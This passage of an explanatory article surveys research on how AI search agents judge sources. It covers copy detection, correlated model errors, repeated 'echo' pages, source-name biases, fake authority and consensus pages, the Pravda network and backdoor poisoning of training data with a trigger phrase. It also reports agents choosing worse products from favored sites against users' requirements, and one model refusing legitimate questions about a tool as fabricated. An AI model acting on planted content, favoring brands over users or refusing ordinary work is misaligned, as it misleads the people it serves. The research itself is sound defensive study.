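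| | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
| Source 2 | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google |
| Source 3 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| Source 4 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| Source 5 | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |

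A simple vote among the sources gives wrong answers for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy, but the answers that sources share can indicate copying. Sources 3 and 4 share two true answers and three false ones, which multiplies the odds that one copied the other by about 94,000. Sources 1 and 2 share three true answers and differ on two others, which multiplies the odds of copying between them by 0.07.

A copier finds 20% of its answers on its own, so its vote counts as 0.2. For Dewitt's employer, the University of Wisconsin then gets 1.4 votes and loses to Microsoft Research, which gets 2. The same weighting gives the right employer for Halevy. For Carey, the wrong answer, BEA, still leads by 1.4 votes to 1, so the method must also weight sources by accuracy to find the right one.

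In these calculations, the true answers were already known. In practice, an agent has to work out together which answers are true and which sources copied, and Dong and colleagues do this by alternating between the two questions. The next table applies their formula to the same five sources and shows how much the result depends on which answers the agent takes to be true.

| Answers taken as true | Factor for copying, Sources 3 and 4 | Factor for copying, Sources 1 and 2 |
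|---|---|---|
| the real ones | 94,000 | 0.07 |
| the majority's | 2.5 | 78 |
| the majority's, with Halevy corrected | 83 | 2.3 |

An agent that trusts the majority will suspect the wrong pair of sources of copying. It mistakes the copied errors for true answers, so the true answers that the two honest sources share look like rare mistakes. Correcting a single answer shifts the suspicion back to Sources 3 and 4, much as one known birthplace corrected the ACCU model's result earlier.

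The formula does not show which of two sources copied the other. One clue is that a copier's accuracy tends to differ between the answers it shares with the other source and the rest of its answers. That comparison needs more than one overlapping text. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps a network of promotional accounts in China, describes an article about a bicycle brand that shares a 2,630-character passage with a page outside the identified network. In one of three runs, the chatbot Wenxin cited both pages for the same claim about the brand. The study could not establish which page came first.

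Popular misconceptions can make independent sources look like copiers. If half of all errors on a question are the same mistake, finding it in two sources raises the odds of copying by a factor of 8 instead of 40. Berti-Equille and colleagues also note that accurate booksellers will have nearly identical catalogues without any copying, and that a copier that updates late or takes only part of the data can look independent.

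This test compares answers and ignores wording, so it can still detect a source that paraphrases what it copies. But it needs many answers from each source, and an agent that has just read ten pages about one bearing has only one answer from each.

### Several AI models as several witnesses

Developers who want a second opinion for an agent often use another language model. Whether that helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. They can share errors even when neither has access to the other's output, because they were trained on much of the same text.

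In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined questions that two models both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

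Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent people would agree on them more often than random choice predicts. These figures therefore do not show how much of the overlap comes from shared training. The cause matters little for an agent that counts votes, though, because the wrong answer gains extra votes either way.

A standard formula turns correlation into a number of votes. Suppose n sources have errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two is r, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. The variance of their average error is then 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be without correlation, so the group is worth

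effective number of votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

As n grows, this approaches 1/r and never passes it.

| Correlation r | 3 sources | 15 sources | Any number of sources, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last row uses a measured correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites as typical for human forecasters. By the formula, the three models together were worth 1.2 independent forecasters.

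That probably exaggerates how alike the models' mistakes are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so luck counts as error. Two perfect forecasters who give 50% for every toss of a fair coin have identical errors, and a correlation of 1, though neither made a mistake. Still, luck is unlikely to explain why all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of that bias in place.

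*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), directly tests voting among models. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without searching the web. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. When models failed on a question, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

The researchers' conclusion that majority voting does not help goes too far. The average model scored about 75%, and the vote was more accurate than eleven of the fifteen models, so it is a good choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best. But if the models' errors had been independent, fifteen models with that average accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time, so shared errors eliminated more than half of the possible gain.

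Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively "know" the answers. The figure is very little evidence of that, because each question had four options, and at least one of fifteen random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

Mixing models from different developers is a common remedy, but it may do less than improving the models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

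p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' chances of accepting a false claim and r is the correlation between their errors. They tested 15 open models with simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

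The formula helps explain this. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and r is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to 4.2%. Asking a second model from another company is therefore a poor substitute for finding a document that settles the question.

### How search agents treat repeated claims

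On the web, a false claim can appear on many pages while the document that refutes it appears once. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, reproduced this with 21 million Wikipedia passages and 1,114 questions that require linking facts from more than one article. They kept the passage with the true answer and added as many as eight "echoes", paraphrased passages that state the same false answer without support. The agents could search four times and saw three passages per search.

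Eight echoes made the agents switch to the false answer on 58% to 73% of the questions they had answered correctly without echoes. For the Qwen2.5 models and Search-R1, an agent trained to search, a single echo was enough on 29% to 48% of these questions. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did about as badly as the 7-billion one. Agents followed true echoes just as readily. Eight true echoes raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%.

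Yang and colleagues traced the effect to how the agents searched, not to the agents counting the echoes as separate witnesses. The echoes filled the top search results, and the agents stopped searching once a passage stated an answer. Search-R1 went from 2.5 searches per question to 1.9. The share of runs that reached the original passage fell from 53–72% with one echo to 20–31% with eight. In the runs that did reach it, agents were fooled 25–34% of the time with eight echoes, no more than the 27–39% with one.

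This comparison is not fully controlled, because the runs that got past eight echoes may have been on easier questions, where any agent would have resisted. Ruling that out would require showing the agent the original passage every time and varying only the number of echoes.

*GraphEcho* (2026) reports that redundant links made agents exploring a network of linked facts return to the same evidence more often. The effect on the agents' verdicts varied from model to model.

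Ordinary training seems to encourage search agents to stop searching early. These agents often learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the behavior developers want. If the program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, it neither penalizes guessing nor rewards checking.

*EchoSpec* proposes a training method of the same name. In the first stage, the agent learns from recorded searches that continue past the echoes to the original passage. The second stage uses reinforcement learning with a different reward. A right answer earns 1 if the agent has found the original passage and 0.25 if it hasn't, while a wrong answer earns −0.1. Declining to answer earns 0 if the question has an answer and 1 if the researchers have deleted the evidence. The agent also earns a small bonus for finding the relevant passages. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B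 with eight false echoes.

| Method | Switched to the false answer | Reached the original passage | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| TrustRAG, a filter that groups similar passages and removes suspicious ones | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| EchoSpec with TrustRAG | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% |

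The first column covers only questions the agent got right without echoes, and the other two cover all questions. The filter alone prevented more switches than the training did, but it could not retrieve a passage the agent had never found. Filters that look for near-identical pages or a shared page structure had no effect, because the echoes were paraphrases. Pairing EchoSpec with a different filter, which drops passages that mean nearly the same thing, gave the highest accuracy in the comparison, 20%. That is still low, but the questions are hard for a small model.

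The agent also remained poor at recognizing missing evidence. After EchoSpec training, it declined to answer 38% of questions whose evidence was missing and 28% of those whose evidence was present. This may be partly because the penalty for a wrong answer was only 0.1, so guessing had a higher expected reward than declining whenever the agent was more than 9% sure.

All of these models date from 2024 or descend from 2024 models, and newer ones may resist better. Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search* describes a test of nine open models. They easily spotted isolated lies, but their average accuracy fell by 22 points when several fake pages repeated one falsehood around a real source. Fake pages never fooled GLM 5.2 or Qwen3.8, though the article does not give the number of questions, so "never" could rest on a small sample.

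### The same report under more names

A November 2026 experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), agents prepared short briefs about events and supplies from other agents' reports. In the misleading cases, an agent received three reports that all rested on one unsupported claim. Agents marked the claim as verified in 45 of 60 cases (75.0%) when the reports came from a single publisher and in 47 of 60 (78.3%) when they came from different publishers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

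Both results can be right, because the experiments varied different things. Yang and colleagues varied the number of pages, and extra pages did harm by keeping accurate information out of the search results. Boots varied only the number of publisher names. The agent always received three reports without searching, so nothing could crowd out better evidence.

The experiment also had little room to detect an effect. In the event briefs, the agent accepted the false claim every time even when it came from a single publisher, so adding publishers could not raise the acceptance rate. In the supply briefs, acceptance rose from 50% to 57%. All the agents ran on one small model, Qwen3-4B, and could see where each report came from. A better test would use a model that usually rejects a single unsupported report, then add publishers while holding the number of reports fixed.

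According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models strongly discount exact repeats, which may be why paraphrases influence them more. Repetition can also reverse a model's preference between two sources. Some of the repeated text an agent retrieves may be its own earlier output.

Having agents check one another does not help much if they all read the same material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which several agents drew on one shared feed. They accepted a rumor more than half the time, both under majority voting and when another model acted as judge, even though the judge could read the original material.

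An agent therefore needs to count a claim's original sources, because the number of pages that repeat it is a poor guide. *LaunderBench* (2026) uses the legal distinction between testimony and hearsay. Testimony comes from a source that established the fact directly, while hearsay has passed through at least one intermediary that did not establish it. "Alder told me" could be either, so the agent has to find out how Alder knew.

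A record of who relied on whom is also useful after someone finds an error. In another part of his study, Boots sent all twelve agents in a network a correction of the false source. When the correction also listed the later reports that had relied on that source, 8.1% of the agents' decisions were still invalid afterwards, compared with 14.4% without the list. The agents also repaired 36 of 63 faulty reports with the list, compared with 16 without it. Even with the list, 27 faulty reports stayed in circulation, and the longer notice may have helped only because it gave more instructions.

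## What makes a language model believe a source, and how publishers exploit it

An agent that has traced a claim to its original source still has to decide how far to believe that source. Credibility is how readily a reader believes a source, and it can differ from reliability. AOG Technics' forged certificates, for example, were credible but unreliable. Readers judge sources by credibility cues, such as an official name or a large readership, which make a source look reliable whether or not it is.

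Credibility also depends on the reader and the subject. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A language model learns which sources to believe from its training. Nobody wrote these preferences down, so researchers have to find them by experiment.

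### Thirteen models and 7,440 invented conflicts

Schuster and colleagues tested which sources a model believes when the facts give no reason to choose. They took 373 fictional entities, such as people, buildings and companies, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth. This gave 7,440 pairs of equally plausible descriptions that contradicted each other on one point. The model could not answer from memory because the entities did not exist. The researchers also invented the sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals.

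Each of 13 open models from 2024 and 2025 read both descriptions and chose between the two values, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each value, first without sources and then with them:

source preference = probability of A with sources named − probability of A without sources

Suppose a model gives value A a probability of 50% before seeing any sources, and 70% when A is attributed to a government agency and value B to a social media user. Its preference for the agency is the difference, 20 percentage points, which excludes any leaning it already had toward A. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because models often favor whichever option comes first.

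All 13 models preferred a value with a named source to one without. Eleven of them ranked government and newspapers above private individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. Models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's academic title, age or gender had little effect.

Without named sources, such a conflict can't be resolved, and a model should say so. Most models seldom did. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", the average probability that models assigned to it ranged from 0.2% for two of the OLMo-2 models to 59% for Qwen2.5 32B. Naming the sources barely changed this figure for most models.

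### The same user, twice

Next, the researchers attributed one value to a government agency in one table and the other value to social media users in two tables. All 13 models now favored the social media value, even when the two social media tables were identical and came from the same user. But when the researchers attributed a single table to two users, the models still favored the government's value.

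Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging these choices. Suppose an agency is right 90% of the time and a user 70%, their errors are independent, and only two values are possible. If one user contradicts the agency, the odds that the agency is right are (0.9 × 0.3) to (0.1 × 0.7), a probability of 79%. A second user who agrees with the first lowers this to 62%.

| Evidence against the agency | Chance that the agency is right | Value the models favored |
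|---|---|---|
| One user, one table | 79% | the agency's |
| The same user, two identical tables | 79% | the user's |
| Two users sharing one table | 62% | the agency's |
| Two users, one table each | 62% | the users' |

These accuracies are only illustrative. If each user were right more than 75% of the time, two of them would outweigh the agency, so the switch in the last row could be reasonable. The switch in the second row is unreasonable at any accuracy, because a copy adds no evidence. There is also no good reason to treat the same two users differently when they appear in the same table.

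Telling the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained one of the smallest models, Gemma 3 4B, on 1,500 conflicts. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. The training penalized the new model for two kinds of departure from the teacher's answers:

penalty = 0.2 × difference when nothing is repeated + 0.8 × difference when one table is repeated

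Both terms use the teacher's answer to the unrepeated table as the standard, so the new model learns to respond to a repeated table as the old one responded to a single table. The researchers trained it with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, with a prompt to consider credibility.

The remedy reduced the effect of repetition but also changed the original preferences between sources. In conflicts between a government agency and an unnamed source, it cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the preference for the agency without repetition from 29.6 points to 21.5. In conflicts between the agency and social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, but the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1. In a test this simple, a program could delete the duplicate instead, but on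 the web that would sometimes discard real corroboration.

### Well-known names

Agents mostly deal with real sources, and models have learned about many of them in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on pairs of news stories or research papers that had the same meaning but were attributed to different outlets or journals. The larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed on which sources they preferred, while the smallest showed little preference.

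The researchers also used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that shows a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each event. Swapping the outlets' names between articles changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favor any outlet had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

A model's stated preferences are a poor guide to which sources it actually favors. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini favored news sources with fewer followers on the social network X, but it favored those with more when choosing between stories. Models also reacted differently to an outlet's age in years and to its founding date, which carry the same information. Only a journal's H5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite its recent papers, had a consistent effect. Schuster and colleagues compared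 stated and actual preferences in 195 combinations of model and source type, and found that the stated preference was stronger but in the same direction in 139 and in the opposite direction in 38.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied agents that ran their own web searches. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position in the search results. All 12 models favored Walmart, but only two favored Target, a similar retailer. Ten favored Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

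These preferences often outweighed the user's wishes. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the agent chose only one. The median rate of choosing the worse item was 68% when it came from a favored site and the better item came from an avoided one, 19% when both sites were neutral, and 2% when the worse item came from the avoided site and the better item from the favored one.

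A favored site's items might also be better in ways that the listed requirements miss, so the researchers swapped the site names and left the text unchanged. In shopping, GPT-5.6 Luna was 27 percentage points more likely to choose the same product under a favored name than under an avoided one, and Llama 4 Maverick was 65 points more likely. The effect was smaller for hotels, between 2.5 and 24 points.

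### When a preference makes sense

Preferring one source to another is rational when the preference reflects how reliable the source is on the subject and adds information that the content does not already provide. Some of the models' preferences meet the first condition. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, models chose a paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, but 19% of the time when it was about computer vision.

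Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products from invented shops. One shop's product was the better one in 80% of the training examples. After training, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time even when both products met the request equally well. The shop's record would be useful to a buyer who couldn't see the products, but these models could see them, so the record added no information about how well each product met the request.

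Agents also use a shop's name to fill gaps in a listing. When the price was missing, some agents explained that the favored retailer usually has low prices, a reasonable guess if true. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings should remove that reason. It cut Tulu 3 8B's choice of the favored retailer from 88% to 59%, but Qwen3.5 27B's only from 96% to 94%. Concern about delivery or returns could justify some of the remaining preference, but hardly justifies choosing the same one of two well-known retailers almost every time.

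Further training can reduce a model's learned preference for a source. Three small models at first chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of pairs where the products were equal. Training them on examples in which each shop had the better product half the time brought this close to 50%. Prompts were less dependable. Telling agents that a web address has no bearing on price changed almost nothing. Telling them that the avoided retailer is usually cheap lowered the favored one's share by 7 to 23 percentage points, but this instruction would work just as well if it were false.

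### Pages written for AI readers

The experiments so far used fixed sources, but publishers can change their pages once they learn what agents respond to. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing pages so that AI systems cite them. It resembles search engine optimization, which aims for a high ranking in search results. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2024 paper and describes newer tools that use language models to rewrite pages automatically.

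Much of this work is harmless. If Alder puts its bearings' load ratings in plain text instead of a photograph, agents and human buyers both benefit. It becomes manipulation when the publisher fakes signs of reliability instead of improving the page. Someone can do this without owning a website by posting comments on other people's sites. Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* reports that user-written material made up about 12% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, far more than in OpenAI's equivalent. The researchers it describes attacked only three open-source research agents, in a simulation, so the 12% measures the Google product's exposure to user-written material, not how often false comments affect its answers.

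### False authority and false consensus

Chen and colleagues measured how often fake pages lead AI agents to recommend what the pages promote. They wrote 44 ordinary questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and for each chose a product or service that a manipulator might want to promote. Agents built on 13 models searched a controlled copy of the web, in which fake pages replaced the first result or the first three. In the false-authority test, one page looked as if it came from an institution. In the false-consensus test, three pages that seemed unrelated, such as an institution's page, a news story and a forum post, all praised the product or service. A combined test used a page that looked authoritative, a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both.

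The table gives the percentage of questions on which the agent recommended the manipulator's choice.

| Model | False authority | False consensus | Combined | All six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 | 9.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.7 | 34.1 | 61.4 | 20.1 |
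| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 | 31.4 |
| Average of all 13 models | 14.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 | 13.4 |

The last column understates the problem because it includes three tests that hid material in a page's code or search summary, where it rarely worked. Even in those tests, false statements succeeded more often than commands. With Gemini 3 Flash, hidden false evidence succeeded on 18.2% of questions and hidden commands on 2.3% (one question out of 44). This supports Schlichtkrull's argument that filtering out commands doesn't protect agents from false statements.

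Every figure applies only if the fake pages have already reached the top of the search results. On the real web, a manipulator would often fail to get them there. Within the top ten, though, the position of the fakes made no significant difference.

The number of apparently separate sources did matter. As the fake consensus grew from one page to two and then three, Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 39% to 55% and then 77%. Repeating a single false authority had almost no effect, whereas repetition reversed the preferences of all 13 models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. Those models were mostly smaller and older, and saw only two or three tables. Gemini 3 Flash saw up to ten search results, most of them genuine, so a copied page made up a smaller share of what it read. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

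Cheaper models were often easier to fool than more expensive ones in the same family, as the Claude and DeepSeek rows show, and buyers have no easy way to know this. A prompt that told agents to examine sources and compare claims lowered the overall rate for all three models that received it, including from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. Changing the surrounding software had less predictable effects. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, false authority worked less often on two of the models but 32 percentage points more often on Gemini 3 Flash.

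Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score may partly reflect a distrust of OpenClaw itself. In a separate test, the researchers asked ten questions about OpenClaw add-ons without planting any false information. Claude gave no useful answer to any of them, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten well, but when the researchers added a false consensus, it recommended an invented add-on every time and gave the command to install it. An agent that distrusts everything unfamiliar will resist manipulation but also reject legitimate new products. Claude was less distrustful of ordinary developer tools, so its suspicion was at least partly specific to OpenClaw.

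Fake authority can be profitable. As a rough calculation, suppose a fake page reaches the agents of 1,000 shoppers and wins 14% of the recommendations, the average in the table. If one recommendation in ten leads to a sale with a profit of £20, the page earns 1,000 × 0.14 × 0.1 × £20 = £280. A language model can write the page for pennies, so most of the cost is in getting it into the results. As more publishers do this, an official-looking page becomes weaker evidence.

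### Questions that hardly anyone has answered

A manipulator can get into the results most easily in a data void, a question on which hardly anyone else has published. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, recalls how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other people that he was a champion hot dog eater, a claim he had made up. Few people would publish a page saying that a particular journalist is not a hot dog champion, so an agent that looks for a contradiction will find none.

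Southern (2026) reports a similar result from a more systematic test in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly had no effect. An invented concept is a perfect data void because its inventor wrote everything available about it.

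Voids also open when something changes in the world. According to Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*, scammers copied the website of the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley after it stopped being an independent business, and the fake stores appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. Charity appeals after a disaster are a likely next case, because donors want to act within hours, before anyone has checked the new charities. In Schlichtkrull's tests, models relayed 99.5% of the deceptive charity documents and 71.4% of the deceptive financial ones. Those models could not search, so the result shows how plausible the appeals looked, not what an agent would have found by checking.

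### Chatbots and fake shops

In September 2026, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade press article, reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT had the highest share of warnings, at 24% of its answers that included a risky site.

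Across all three chatbots, about 9% of answers contained a risky site and about 5% recommended one. The share with a risky site fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. Podqi sells protection against counterfeits, so it has an interest in high numbers. It counted suspected counterfeit sellers as risky, as well as abandoned web addresses, which are harmless until a scammer takes them over. Nobody measured how many shoppers followed the links or lost money.

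Questions about international delivery and regional sites produced risky addresses in 16% of answers, and chatbots sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. This is another data void. A brand with no Norwegian shop seldom publishes a page saying so, which lets scammers fill the gap with a fake one. In one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands, which have more genuine pages to compete with the fakes.

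### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute about planted content concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. Few people read them, and some researchers suspect that the network is really aimed at AI systems. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers and debunked them in 48%. The remaining answers gave no useful information.

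Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They asked four chatbots 13 questions. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% mentioned sites in the network, often with a warning. The links mostly came up on narrow subjects that credible outlets had barely covered, so the researchers blamed gaps in the available information more than a deliberate effort to influence chatbots.

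The choice of questions can explain much of the difference. NewsGuard used only claims that the network was known to have spread, and asked about each one neutrally, as someone who already believed it, and as someone who wanted help spreading it. The Harvard questions were not limited to such obscure claims. If chatbots failed on 35% of obscure questions and 3% of well-covered ones, an audit with only obscure questions would find a 35% failure rate, while one in which a tenth of the questions were obscure would find about 6%. Both figures would be correct for the questions used, but ordinary users would see a different rate, depending on what they ask.

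The two explanations are also compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles will become the only source on many subjects that few others cover, whether or not it meant to influence chatbots. For an agent, the network's intent matters less than the remedy. Blocking known sites works until the network registers new ones, whereas a credible article on the neglected subject gives every agent something to compare with the network's claims.

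The latest figures are better. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on 15 false claims that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). This result isn't directly comparable with the 2025 one, because the claims came from three countries rather than specifically from the Pravda network, and the questions were either neutral or assumed that the claim was true, with none asking for help to spread it. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

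NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, a comparison that the 2025 audit lacked. Compared with the first page of search results, chatbots left a falsehood wholly unchallenged less often, but the AI summaries above the results did so more often. False authority still worked in some cases. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI's answer included no note of caution until the sixth paragraph.

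Sparse coverage remained a weak point. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which models gave more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. This does not show that the sites caused the failures, because obscure questions would lead to both failures and citations of those sites.

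### Planted training data

Publishers can also try to influence a model by planting documents in the text it learns from. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever their input contained a certain phrase. The number stayed about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Making a model believe a false claim is probably harder, because genuine documents on the subject compete with the planted ones, whereas only the planted documents contained the trigger phrase. Honest publishers can also influence models through training data. Wack and other researchers found that adding fact-checking articles to it may greatly improve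 a model's answers about false claims.

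## When a source contradicts what the model remembers

An agent may find that a page or tool result contradicts what the model remembers. The model's memory can be wrong because someone planted false training data or, more commonly, because the world has changed since training.

### Two kinds of conflict, two opposite errors

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between a model's memory and its context, or between two documents in the context. When two documents conflict, the model often chooses between them based on credibility cues, such as a well-known name. When a document contradicts the model's memory, the model also has to assess how reliable that memory is.

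When a source contradicts what a model remembers, the model can err by accepting a false source or by keeping an outdated memory. Google's AI search summaries made the first error in May 2024, when they repeated a joke from a forum and advised people to put glue on pizza. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) describes the second error. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3, it would not accept that the year was 2025. Its training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet access at first. According to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model accused Karpathy of trickery, then apologized once it could go online.

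### How far to defer to the source

Suppose the purchasing agent needs to know whether a bearing fits a certain engine. The model remembers that it does, and a parts database returns that it doesn't. Let p be the probability that memory is right on such a question, and A the probability that the database is right, and let their errors be independent. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right, so the contradiction can arise in two ways:

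- The database is right and memory is wrong, with probability A(1 − p).
- Memory is right and the database is wrong, with probability p(1 − A).

The chance that the database is right, given that the two disagree, is the first probability as a share of the total:

chance that the source is right = A(1 − p) ÷ (A(1 − p) + p(1 − A))

With A = 0.9 and p = 0.7, this is 0.79, the same as for the government agency that one social media user contradicted. The contradiction makes the database less believable than usual, but the agent should still follow the database. The table gives the result for other values.

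| Memory is right | Source is right 70% of the time | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| 70% | 50% | 79% | 98% |
| 90% | 21% | 50% | 92% |
| 99% | 2% | 8% | 50% |

The source is more likely to be right than the model's memory whenever A is greater than p. If a question has more than two possible answers, both can be wrong. With ten possible false answers and the same A and p, the source has a 74% chance of being right and memory 19%, with a 7% chance that both are wrong.

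A model rarely knows how reliable its memory or the source is. The reliability of its memory also varies from question to question, since the head of a company can change but the author of a novel doesn't. If a model is right 70% of the time but believes it is right 95% of the time, it will misjudge a disagreement with a source that is right 90% of the time. It will put the chance that the source is right at 32% instead of 79%, and will keep its own answer even though the source is more likely to be right.

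When A is uncertain, the contradiction is also evidence about the source. Suppose the database is equally likely to be a good one that is right 95% of the time or a useless one that is right half the time. Its average accuracy is 72.5%, and with p = 0.7 the formula gives a 53% chance that it is right this time. The contradiction also lowers the chance that the database is good from 50% to 39%, because a useless database contradicts a mostly correct memory more often. If the memory is wrong, this reasoning leads the agent to distrust a good source. To detect that mistake, the agent needs to test the database on some questions with known answers.

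### Why no fixed rule avoids both errors

"Trust the tool" is the right rule when A is greater than p, and "trust your memory" is right when it is smaller. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show what this means for a system that has to choose its rule in advance. They score a system by the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. If a share f of the documents is right, then

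score = f × (score with right documents) + (1 − f) × (score with wrong documents)

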